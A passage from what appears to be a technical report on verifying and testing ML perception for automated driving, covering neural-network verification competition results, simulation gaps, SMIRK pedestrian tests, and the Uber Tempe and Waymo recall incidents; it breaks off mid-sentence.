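ACAS Xu suits proof unusually well because its inputs are physical quantities such as speed and direction. An engineer can therefore state a property for a whole class of encounters, for example all those in which the other aircraft is far away and slower. Nobody can describe "all images with a pedestrian" as a range of pixel values, so engineers usually prove that a camera network is robust to small changes in individual images.

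### The state of the art in 2026

VNN-COMP compares tools on the same networks and properties every year. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for each wrong answer, and gets nothing if it cannot decide. The organisers then scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools. Thirteen took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, won both years. In 2026 it scored 2,344 out of 2,400 in the main track and settled 3,164 of 3,373 properties. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Its developers at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent write it in two months. PyRAT, from the French research agency CEA, came third with 1,814. A deliberately simple tool settled 1,551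 properties, so nearly half of the problems were fairly easy.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the benchmarks closest to driving, with two others for scale.

| Benchmark | Network | What may vary | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Three classifiers, 0.9–1.8 million parameters | All pixels, in images from 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small object detector | Reduced version of YOLOv2 | All pixels, in images of 52 × 52 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
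| CCTSDB YOLO | About 100,000 parameters | Two inputs | 11 | 28 | 0 |
| Distance to the vehicle ahead | 0.5–68 million parameters | Five inputs to an image generator | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million parameters | 1.2 million inputs | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | From one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The poor traffic-sign result reflects weaknesses in the networks rather than in the tool. Two of the three networks classify more than 95% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark uses three images per network and allows each pixel to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps, presumably out of 255. In 36 of the 45 cases, α,β-CROWN found a change within the bound that changed the network's answer. It could not prove robustness in any of the other nine, even with up to eight minutes for each.

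The small object detector did much better, probably in part because its developers trained it on images altered to fool it. The property is also narrow, since it requires only that at least one box still identify the object with enough confidence. This covers missed objects but not false boxes elsewhere in the image. The input has 8,112 values, compared with over six million in a high-definition frame.

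Paterson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that these methods do not yet scale to many of the networks used in industry. The VGG-16 result shows that a large number of parameters does not by itself prevent a proof. But its 150,528 inputs, about a fortieth of the number in a high-definition frame, are the most for which any tool in the competition proved a property. For the Collins Aerospace network, which has far more inputs, the tools found only counterexamples.

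Developers can train a network to make proof easier, but this usually reduces its accuracy. The competition includes CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained this way. One classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 66.0% with pixel changes of up to 2/255. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design was 57.2% accurate, and the tool proved robustness for 35.5%. A pedestrian detector that must find 93% of people could not meet that requirement with such a loss of accuracy.

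### From pixels to the road

In the AMLAS argument, claim G5.4 is that formal verification shows the chosen properties hold. It depends on G5.7, that the proof is correct for the model, and on G5.8, that the mathematical description is close enough to the real model and its environment. The team must also justify, in J5.2, that the properties capture the intent of the safety requirement, which is the hardest part for pixel bounds.

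Hawkins and colleagues point out that a user can learn little about rain from a proof for pixel changes below 0.06. In the fog formula, if the fog has a brightness of 0.8 and the darkest pixel is 0.2, fog at level ε changes that pixel by 0.6ε, so the bound of 0.06 covers fog levels only up to 0.1. The bounds in the competition are often much smaller, such as 1/255, or about 0.004. They are most useful against an attacker who can alter individual pixels, or against slight sensor noise.

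Pixel bounds can also favour the wrong model. Paterson, Wu and colleagues compared two small sign classifiers on the same images:

| Image | Smallest harmful pixel change, model 1A | Model 1B | Smallest harmful fog level, model 1A | Model 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

On image 4, model 1B tolerates pixel changes three times as large as model 1A does, but 1A tolerates more fog. On image 114, both models tolerate the same size of pixel change, but 1A tolerates twice as much fog.

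A proof about fog is therefore more relevant than one about pixels, but it depends on how well the formula describes fog. In DeepCert, such proofs were also feasible only for simple networks. The two sign classifiers in the table classify 81.6% and 84.7% of clear images correctly, far below the best classifiers. A proof about a realistic kind of change can also be limited to tiny amounts of it. One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns indoor camera movement, and its examples are a shift of 0.01 mm and a turn of 0.00025°, both of which a car's vibration would probably exceed.

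Engineers can also let an image generator define the changes. In the benchmark for estimating the distance to the vehicle ahead, one network generates a road scene from that distance and four other numbers, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. A proof then covers every picture that the generator can produce from the chosen ranges of those numbers, but not vehicles or kinds of weather that the generator cannot produce.

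### From sampled images to other images

A proof of local robustness covers only small changes to the images that the team has checked. A proof for an image of SMIRK's woman in business dress does not cover the construction worker, because small changes to the pixels cannot turn one figure into the other. Proofs for every verification image would still cover only SMIRK's three figures.

A team can, however, combine proof with sampling. Suppose it draws 2,995 independent images at random from real use and proves for each one that the detector finds the pedestrian at every fog level up to 0.3. By the zero-failure formula, the team can then claim with 95% confidence that this property fails for at most 0.1% of such images. The proofs replace many fog tests on each image, but the team needs as many images as it would without them.

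### From mathematics to the computer in the car

Most proofs assume that a network computes with exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in a different order from the computer that ran the proof. If the network's score is very close to the decision threshold, the difference in rounding can change its decision.

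The problem has affected the competition. α,β-CROWN proved 34 of an adaptive cruise controller's 50 properties and found counterexamples for the other 16. Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples, so each must have contradicted α,β-CROWN on at least one property, yet no tool lost points. The rules probably explain this. If a counterexample works only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the organisers award points for it but do not count it as evidence against another tool's proof.

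PyRAT accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. For other tools, a team can require the score to stay above the threshold by a margin larger than any plausible rounding error. The team also has to check the version of the network that will run in the car, because engineers often convert a network to lower precision to make it faster, and a proof about the original does not automatically apply to the converted one.

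The tools can also contain bugs. Eight of the thirteen gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Agate did so 955 times, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, and even α,β-CROWN did so once. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of transformers that classify images, ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT received full points because no tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the cases in which a standard attack could find one.

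A safety team can reduce this risk by running two independently written tools and investigating every disagreement. It would be better if each tool produced a proof that a much simpler program could check. Ladner and colleagues list this as a long-term goal for the competition.

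## Simulated driving with the model in the vehicle

Even a proof about the exact network in the car covers only its outputs for single images. As a car approaches a pedestrian, its camera takes dozens of images. Whether the car hits the pedestrian depends on when the network makes its detections, what the rest of the software does with them and how quickly the car can stop. Engineers therefore also test the model as part of the whole system (stage 6 of AMLAS), often in a simulator.

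### When a missed frame matters

Suppose a car travels at 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), takes ten images per second and brakes at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on dry asphalt. It needs 19.4² / (2 × 8), or about 24 m, to stop. SMIRK starts checking camera images four seconds before a possible collision, at about 78 m, so the camera takes about 28 images in the 54 m before the car must brake. A detector that misses 7% of images at random would almost never cause a collision here, but one that misses the same pedestrian in 30 consecutive images would, even if its overall miss rate were much lower. If the pedestrian steps out 25 m ahead, a single miss makes it too late to stop, because the car covers 1.9 m between images and has less than that to spare.

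Software can bridge short gaps in detection. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, another object briefly hides a pedestrian. Because people do not vanish, the system can ignore a few frames without a detection. In another of their examples, a detector is right in only 80% of frames, and the system uses the majority result from a series of frames. With five frames, the majority is right 94% of the time if errors are independent, but only 80% of the time if errors always last for the whole series. Voting also takes time, because the system needs at least three detections, and at 70 km/h the car travels about 4 m between the first and the third.

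### Fixed images and closed loops

In offline, or open-loop, testing, the model receives a fixed set of images that its output doesn't affect. In online, or closed-loop, testing, its output controls the car and so affects the next camera images. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) compared the two for three public networks that steer a car from camera images, using 90 scenarios they generated in PreScan, a commercial simulator. A network failed offline if its average steering error was 2.5° or more, and online if the car strayed about 1 m or more from the centre of its lane.

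| Network | Failed offline | Failed online | Passed offline but failed online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 37 of 90 | 76 of 90 | 40 of 53 |
| Chauffeur | 15 of 90 | 72 of 90 | 57 of 75 |
| Komanda | 24 of 90 | 76 of 90 | 53 of 66 |

The offline and online tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios for the three networks. An offline failure reliably predicted an online one, which occurred in 74 of 76 such cases. The two exceptions were close to both limits, and the road was too short for the car to drift further. An offline pass was weak evidence that the car would pass online. Autumn failed online in 84% of all scenarios and in 75% of those it had passed offline, and for the other two networks the difference was only about four percentage points.

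In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° on every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 m from the centre of its lane. Small steering errors had built up, as in the tests on the Volkswagen Passat. The offline score averages the size of the errors and ignores their direction, so a network that steers too far left on some images and too far right on others can score the same as one that always steers too far left.

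Ul Haq and colleagues derived the 2.5° limit by assuming that a car at 30 km/h heads in the wrong direction for 2.7 seconds, which takes it about 1 m off course. They report that a stricter limit changes the exact percentages but not the conclusion. They also looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough, such as straight roads. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no rule that predicted agreement between offline and online testing with more than 71% accuracy.

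These networks were weak: each failed at least 80% of its online scenarios. The result also applies most directly to models that steer. An error by SMIRK's detector can only make the car brake late, needlessly or not at all, so it cannot push the car out of its lane.

The mismatch that Lambertenghi and colleagues found on the Passat was weaker. The rank correlation between steering error on recorded images and failure on the road was 0.56 for the camera network, and the correlation between lost detections and failure was 0.40 for the lidar system. Results on recorded data therefore partly predicted failure, but none of the five camera changes with the largest effects on recordings were among the five that caused the most failures on the road. Artificial raindrops had the ninth-largest effect on recordings, but the car still completed the route at the highest intensity. With a filter that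 ranked about thirtieth, the car crashed after completing 96% of the route.

Brief gaps in detection may explain some of the lidar failures. In successful runs, the system detected vehicles within 5 m at least 94% of the time, but some detections disappeared and reappeared between frames. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that even a brief gap can cause a collision. This explanation is plausible but has not been confirmed by measurement, because the 94% figure excludes the failed runs.

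### SMIRK's 25 pedestrian runs

Borg and colleagues tested the complete SMIRK system in 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, chosen to combine different positions, speeds and appearances. In every run, SMIRK began to brake as soon as the radar reported a possible collision within four seconds. The camera side of the system therefore caused no delay, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two of the runs.

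| | Run 5 | Run 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Woman in business dress, running towards the car | Woman in casual clothes, walking diagonally towards the car |
| Starting distance | 20 m | 15 m |
| Car's starting speed | 16 m/s (58 km/h) | 11 m/s (40 km/h) |
| Speed at collision | 15.99 m/s (58 km/h) | 3.11 m/s (11 km/h) |

Both women started so close that the four-second warning was impossible. In run 5, the car and the woman approached each other at 19 m/s, which left about one second. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would need two seconds and 16 m to stop, and she would run 6 m towards it in that time. The total of 22 m is more than the 20 m available, so no detector could have prevented this collision.

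The short distance does not explain the speeds, though. Hard braking from the start would have slowed the car in run 5 to about 3.4 m/s before it hit the woman, but the car lost only 0.01 m/s. In run 9, the car needed less than 8 m to stop and should not have reached her at all. Either the radar reported the women late or the brakes acted slowly or weakly, and improving the detector would not help in either case. Borg and colleagues' results table does not show which happened, because it gives the delay between the radar's warning and the start of braking but not the time of the warning or the braking force.

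Both runs passed because the test required only that SMIRK start braking. This matches SMIRK's top-level requirement, which covers when it brakes, not whether it avoids a collision. The team recorded each collision and its speed but didn't use them to decide whether a run passed. Schäfer and Cichon, by contrast, judged their simulated locomotive by whether it crashed or stopped safely. A fairer rule for a car might allow a collision only if braking hard from the first possible moment could not have prevented it, and also limit the impact speed. Both runs would fail under that rule, run 5 because of its impact speed.

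Borg and colleagues report only that the repeats with random changes of up to 10% passed, so those repeats may include further collisions. In run 15, the car started at 15 m/s and came within 1 m of the pedestrian. Starting 10% faster would add about 3 m to the braking distance.

Not all of the pedestrians were new to the detector, either. The man in business dress, who appears in runs 7, 8, 15 and 20, was one of the three figures in the training data. Another nine runs use figures from the internal test data, and only 12 use the three verification figures.

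The list of scenarios and the table of results disagree in places. Runs 11 and 17 should start less than 25 m from the pedestrian, but the smallest distances recorded in them are 33 m and 32 m. The car in run 6 should travel at 15–20 m/s, but the results list 3.73 m/s. According to the results, 13 of the 25 runs started at 6 m/s (22 km/h) or less, and only five at 15 m/s or more. The tests are therefore better evidence about slow driving than about driving at the 70 km/h that SMIRK's ODD allows. Even if the runs were a random sample, 25 passes would rule out only failure rates above about 11%.

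### Searching for failures

SMIRK's team fixed its scenarios in advance. In search-based testing, the result of each run helps to choose the next ones. A typical search works like this:

1. The program runs a small set of random scenarios.
2. It scores each by how close it came to failure, for example by the smallest distance between car and pedestrian.
3. It keeps the most dangerous scenarios and makes new ones by changing their values slightly or combining two of them.
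4. It runs the new scenarios and repeats the process until it runs out of time.

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues applied this idea to driver-assistance systems in 2016, and Ebadi and colleagues used it in 2021 to test pedestrian detection in Baidu's Apollo driving software. Borg and colleagues suggest SMIRK as a benchmark for such methods.

A search finds different failures depending on how it scores each run. In three of SMIRK's runs, the car missed the pedestrian by only 1 m, 3 m and 4 m. A search for small distances would start from these and might soon find collisions, but many would resemble run 5, where the pedestrian appears too late for any car to stop. To find faults in the detector, the team could instead score the detector's confidence. SMIRK accepts a detection at 0.448, so a pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.5 is closer to being missed than one with 0.9, and the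 search can move toward scenarios where confidence is lower. The delay between the radar's warning and braking would be a worse score because it was zero in all 25 runs, so the search could not use it to tell which runs were closer to failure.

The share of runs that fail in a search measures how well the search finds failures, not how often the component fails on the road. Suppose a component fails in 1 of 1,000 real encounters, and a search finds 600 failures in 2,000 runs. That 30% would rise if more of the runs simulated conditions where the component fails, even though the component had not changed. Many of the 600 failures may also be near-copies, such as the same encounter at 14.9 and 15.0 m/s.

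Reweighting can correct for a test set with too much fog, but it is rarely possible here because it requires knowing how likely the team was to choose each scenario. In an evolutionary search, that probability depends on all the earlier results. The team can instead use the search to find a dangerous region and then sample that region at random. If the region makes up 0.2% of real encounters and the component fails in half of the sampled ones, failures there occur in about 0.1% of all real encounters. Failures outside the region add to that rate.

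A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety, because a different score might have led it to some. A search that does find failures can also mislead, because the program looks for anything that makes the run go wrong, including flaws in the simulator.

### Is the test platform close enough to the real one?

Claim G5.6 is that the test platform is similar enough to the one in the vehicle. Hawkins and colleagues do not break this claim down further. For tests of the whole system, they require "sufficient confidence" that a simulator represents the real environment. They warn that simulators often handle sensor noise, such as reflections in lidar data, poorly and that friction on worn surfaces is very difficult to simulate. They therefore want engineers to use the real system, or at least its real hardware, wherever possible.

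A team can make the claim easier to check by dividing it up. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, divide a test into six components: the scenario, other road users, perception, localisation, actuation, and the computer with its driving software. For a real version of SMIRK, five of these components would raise questions:

| Component | In SMIRK's tests | What a real car would require |
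|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Nearly unchanging scenery with moving clouds | Evidence from real roads, where the background varies |
| Road users | Catalogue figures moving in straight lines | Evidence that real people look and move similarly enough |
| Perception | Simulated camera; one radar signature for all pedestrians | Comparison with recordings from the car's own sensors |
| Actuation | Simulated brakes | Measured delay and braking force |
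| Computer and software | Python code; at most 51.6 ms per image | Timing of the final code on the car's computer |

The radar entry matters because SMIRK's camera check depends on the radar. Borg and colleagues gave all the simple shapes the same spherical signature and acknowledge that more elaborate signatures might have changed the results.

Engineers can also replace simulated parts with real ones in steps. In software-in-the-loop testing, the real driving software runs in a simulated world. Hardware-in-the-loop testing adds physical hardware, such as the car's computer. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car responds to partly or fully virtual surroundings, for instance by braking on an empty track for a simulated pedestrian. If a result changes when engineers replace only the simulated brakes with real ones, the simulated brakes are the likely cause. These labels don't specify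 which parts are real, so a safety case has to list those parts.

### How large is the gap?

A simulator that is easier than real driving hides failures and gives engineers false confidence. For a safety case, this is a greater danger than the false alarms created by a simulator that is harder than real driving, which lead engineers to spend time on faults that the car does not have.

Ul Haq and colleagues measured the gap for their three steering networks. They generated 100 sunny scenarios and matched 92 of them to stretches of a real drive with similar steering. They then compared each network's error on the real and simulated images.

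| Network | Average error on the real test drive | Average difference between real and simulated | Pairs that differ by no more than 2.5° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 0.9° | 0.7° | 95.6% |
| Chauffeur | 1.4° | 2.0° | 66.3% |
| Komanda | 1.0° | 0.6° | 96.7% |

They conclude that simulated images are a reliable substitute for real ones, which seems too generous. The 2.5° tolerance is about two to three times the networks' error on real images and equals the pass/fail limit in their offline test. For Chauffeur, the average difference is larger than the error. All its mismatched pairs had larger errors on the simulated images, so the simulator would mainly have caused false alarms. The real drive was also entirely sunny, so the comparison cannot validate the simulated rain, snow and fog in the main experiment's 90 scenarios.

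A result can also depend on which simulator the team uses. Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators, and they recommend moving SMIRK to other simulators. Agreement between two simulators would not prove that either matches reality, because both may leave out the same thing.

Newer simulators use generative models to make their images look more real. Some make a simulated picture look like a photograph. Others use diffusion models, which build images out of noise, or neural rendering, which reconstructs a recorded street so that a virtual camera can move through it. Lambertenghi and colleagues count the results as synthetic even when a model has learned their appearance from real measurements. A generated street may look convincing even though the generator has blurred a distant child or moved a lane marking,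 which would make the original label wrong. A useful measurement therefore compares how a driving system behaves on matching real, simulated and generated images. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe one study of image translation that did this.

Such evidence is often narrow. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, of which 76% tried to reduce it and 94% reported some kind of measurement or validation. Only 61 used measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data and perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics, and safety outcomes. Most of the studies therefore cannot show whether more realistic images also make the simulated car drive more like the real one. Even the 61 do not establish which differences between simulation and reality change whether the car passes a test.

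### Validating a simulator

The most direct check is to run the same encounters in reality and in simulation. Engineers can use a dummy on a test track, record the movements of the car and the dummy, and recreate them in the simulator. They can then compare:

1. the sensor data, such as the number of lidar points on the dummy;
2. the detector's output, including the distance at which it first finds the dummy;
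3. the car's motion, such as the delay before it slows down;
4. the verdict, meaning whether the car hits the dummy.

Published studies usually cover part of this list. Lambertenghi and colleagues describe one study that compared real and simulated lidar data while keeping the scenario and the movements the same, and another that compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a virtual copy. Closed-loop tests are cheap with a small car, but the results may not apply to a full-size one.

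A simulator can agree with the real car in most encounters and still miss most of the real failures. Suppose a team runs 100 matched encounters, and the real car fails in 10. The simulator reproduces 4 of these failures and reports 2 that did not happen. The verdicts agree in 92% of encounters, but the simulator has missed 6 of the 10 real failures. The team should therefore report missed failures and false alarms separately. With only 10 real failures, the estimated miss rate is uncertain, and so is the argument that depends on it.

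The encounters must also be ones that developers didn't use to build the simulator. Developers often use real measurements to set its friction, sensor noise or image style, and it will match those measurements well. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore distinguish real data used to build a simulator from real data used to test it, much as AMLAS separates development data from verification data. Validation also applies only to the conditions tested, so validating a simulator for braking in daylight doesn't validate it for braking in rain.

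Some simulators give different results when a team repeats the same scenario. If a simulated car hits the dummy in 3 runs out of 10, a single run may match the track test by chance. The team has to repeat each simulated encounter and compare how often the car fails, and ideally repeat the track test as well.

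## Failures observed on public roads

Vehicles on public roads encounter combinations of people, weather and roadworks that nobody chose for a test. Engineers can learn from a failure there what the earlier evidence left out, if they can work out which part of the vehicle failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, sometimes publishes enough detail for outsiders to identify that part too. The road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), publishes recall filings, in which manufacturers give their own short accounts of a defect.

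### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car under the control of Uber's self-driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The street was lit, but there was no crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software classified the woman:

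| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Standing still and along the next lane in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
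| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected her early enough, when she was more than 100 m away. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions. It then had no record of her movement to use in predicting that she was crossing.

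A correct prediction even 2.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 49 m away, could have prevented the crash. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², with deceleration increasing at no more than 5 m/s³. Braking at these limits would have stopped the car in about 42 m if the brakes had responded at once.

The requirements were partly at fault for the wrong classes, which look like a failure of a learned component. The NTSB wrote that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from someone's speed, but only if it continuously classified that person as a pedestrian. The NTSB also says the software failed to classify her as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. If so, training on more pictures of people with bicycles might not have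 fixed the problem.

The braking rules were a separate weakness. The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was worried about false alarms. After that second, the software was designed to brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Braking hard could no longer prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

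Uber relied on the operator to cover these limitations, but she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. Uber had also configured the car to switch off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

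The crash happened inside Uber's ODD, which allowed testing at night, on urban roads and at up to 45 mph. Uber's cars had already driven the route, an 11.2-mile loop, about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles if each trip was a full loop. That distance is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare kind of pedestrian crossing, especially when an operator can take over before a mistake has consequences. Earlier crashes gave little warning either. Of 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, 33 involved another vehicle hitting Uber's, and none involved an Uber car hitting a pedestrian.

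A fairly small scenario test could have exposed the problem if its parameters had included whether the pedestrian crossed at a crosswalk and what they were pushing or carrying. The team would also have needed a requirement for whole encounters, such as a limit on how often the system may reclassify the pedestrian as the car approaches. A score for single images would count misclassifications but not the loss of tracking history after each change.

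### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Because it owns the cars, a recall usually means updating their software or restricting where they drive. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025 because some had stopped, or begun to stop, for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were flashing or its stop arm was out.

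In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. The feature had not caused this behaviour until the software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, so the car moved off.

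The cars were already stopping, so they had probably recognised the bus and its signals. The fault lay in how prediction and planning worked together. It is unclear from the filing whether the prediction method was learned. If it was, Waymo could have improved a learned component by its own measures and still made the vehicle less safe.

School buses on city streets were inside the ODD, but a test with one could still have missed the fault. A simulated run that ended as soon as the car stopped would have counted as a pass. The run has to continue until the bus retracts its stop arm, and the scenarios should vary the length of the stop and whether another priority vehicle is waiting. Waymo would also have had to rerun the scenarios on the August release, because earlier releases would have passed.

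The first known event was on 22 September 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that media reports prompted the regulator to open an investigation on 17 October. Waymo updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 traffic citations to the defect, but no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas. According to a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and its software sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The immediate error was the assistant's, but the query suggests that the software had not recognized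 the bus or its signals with confidence. Tests of the driving software alone would not have measured how often remote assistants give wrong answers. Waymo could measure this by showing them recorded scenes with known answers, under the same time pressure as in service.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the update had been adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the update. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) cites counts from schools of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo responded that it had received no school-bus citation since March. The original defect may be gone while other defects cause the same visible failure, and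 the inquiry is meant to establish the causes.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected possible flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles. Detection worked at least well enough to slow the car, so the failure lay in the required response or the planning. A test set that scored only whether the car detected water would have missed this failure. The tests also needed to vary water depth and road speed and check whether the car stopped.

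As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), using weather-based restrictions and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads that might flood. NHTSA (2026) replied that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy. Restricting operation can reduce the risk within hours, but part of the safety argument then depends on the weather forecast and the map.

Closed freeway lanes have been harder to handle. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes the defect to the software giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or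 failing to recognize the construction zone". Outsiders can't tell from this wording whether perception, planning or both failed in each event.

Waymo's remedy was a software update that improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, but its cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo changed the software again on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes, and three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, citing the recall notice).

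California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. On 19 November, Waymo filed recall 26E086, which covers 4,488 vehicles, and a second recall over cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo has stopped all freeway driving while it works on a solution. The notice describes failures to recognise closed lanes properly and to avoid them, so it remains unclear how much of the fault lies in perception and how much in planning.

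Freeways were inside Waymo's ODD, and roadworks are a normal part of them. "Temporary changes" is one of the six layers on the PEGASUS checklist, so a team could have checked off that layer and still missed these failures. Useful tests would vary finer details: closure signs at a ramp, the spacing of cones, an approach from an adjacent lane, and another hazard nearby that gives the car a reason to leave its lane. The May failures suggest testing the nearby hazard in combination with the other three.

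The events also came in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Cars that run the same software can all fail at the same unfamiliar closure, so seven incidents in a day are not seven independent tests, and a fleet can repeat a mistake many times before anyone intervenes.

### What crash rates measure

In September 2026, Waymo said its cars' rate of serious crashes was 95% below that of human drivers, a figure Rivers repeats. The reliability of that figure depends on the number of crashes behind it. If human drivers would have had 20 serious crashes over the same distance and the automated cars had one, the reduction is 95%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 99.9%. With 5 crashes instead of an expected 100, the reduction is the same, but the interval narrows to about 88% to 98%. Neither interval includes uncertainty in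 the human rate.

Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published intervals for an earlier period in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). The distance covers driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. They compared it with human crash rates for the same types of vehicle and road in the same places. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections:

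| Intersection crashes between vehicles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| With an airbag deployment | 91% | 76% to 98% |

This is strong evidence that the cars, as Waymo operated them then, had far fewer such crashes than human drivers. The distance is much too short to show a low rate of deaths, which requires 275 million miles under the zero-failure formula.

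Crash rates also leave out most of the failures above, including the 12 school-bus citations and the 11 closed-lane incidents in the autumn. They may also count a crash against a car that had little chance to avoid it. NHTSA (2026) is investigating a case in which a Waymo car struck a child who ran from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. This crash counts the same whether the car reacted late or as well as any driver could have.

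Nor can a crash rate isolate a detector. As a simple model,

crashes per million miles = b + e × m × q

where e is the number of encounters with pedestrians per million miles, m the share in which the detector fails, q the share of those failures that end in a crash, and b the rate of all other crashes. With 1,000 encounters, m = 1% and q = 0.1% add 0.01 crashes per million miles. So do m = 0.1% and q = 1%, although the second detector fails a tenth as often. A different planner or better brakes can change q without any change to the detector. To measure m, engineers need logs of every encounter, including those that ended safely, and a reliable way to find the pedestrians whom the detector missed.

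The software also changes while the miles accumulate. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software that predates a release on 7 November 2024, and later recalls mention releases or updates in August and November 2025 and in June and November 2026. The data from Kusano and colleagues end seven months before the release that made cars drive on past school buses, so they could not include that fault. Miles driven on old software support a new version only as far as the company can show that the new version is no worse.

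### Returning a failure to the safety case

Engineers should trace a failure to the earliest stage of AMLAS that allowed it. If Uber had only retrained its classifier after the Tempe crash, the car would still have discarded a person's track the next time it reclassified them. Uber changed the software to keep the track and brake hard even when a collision is unavoidable, and it re-enabled Volvo's emergency braking.

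A team could work through a failure in this order:

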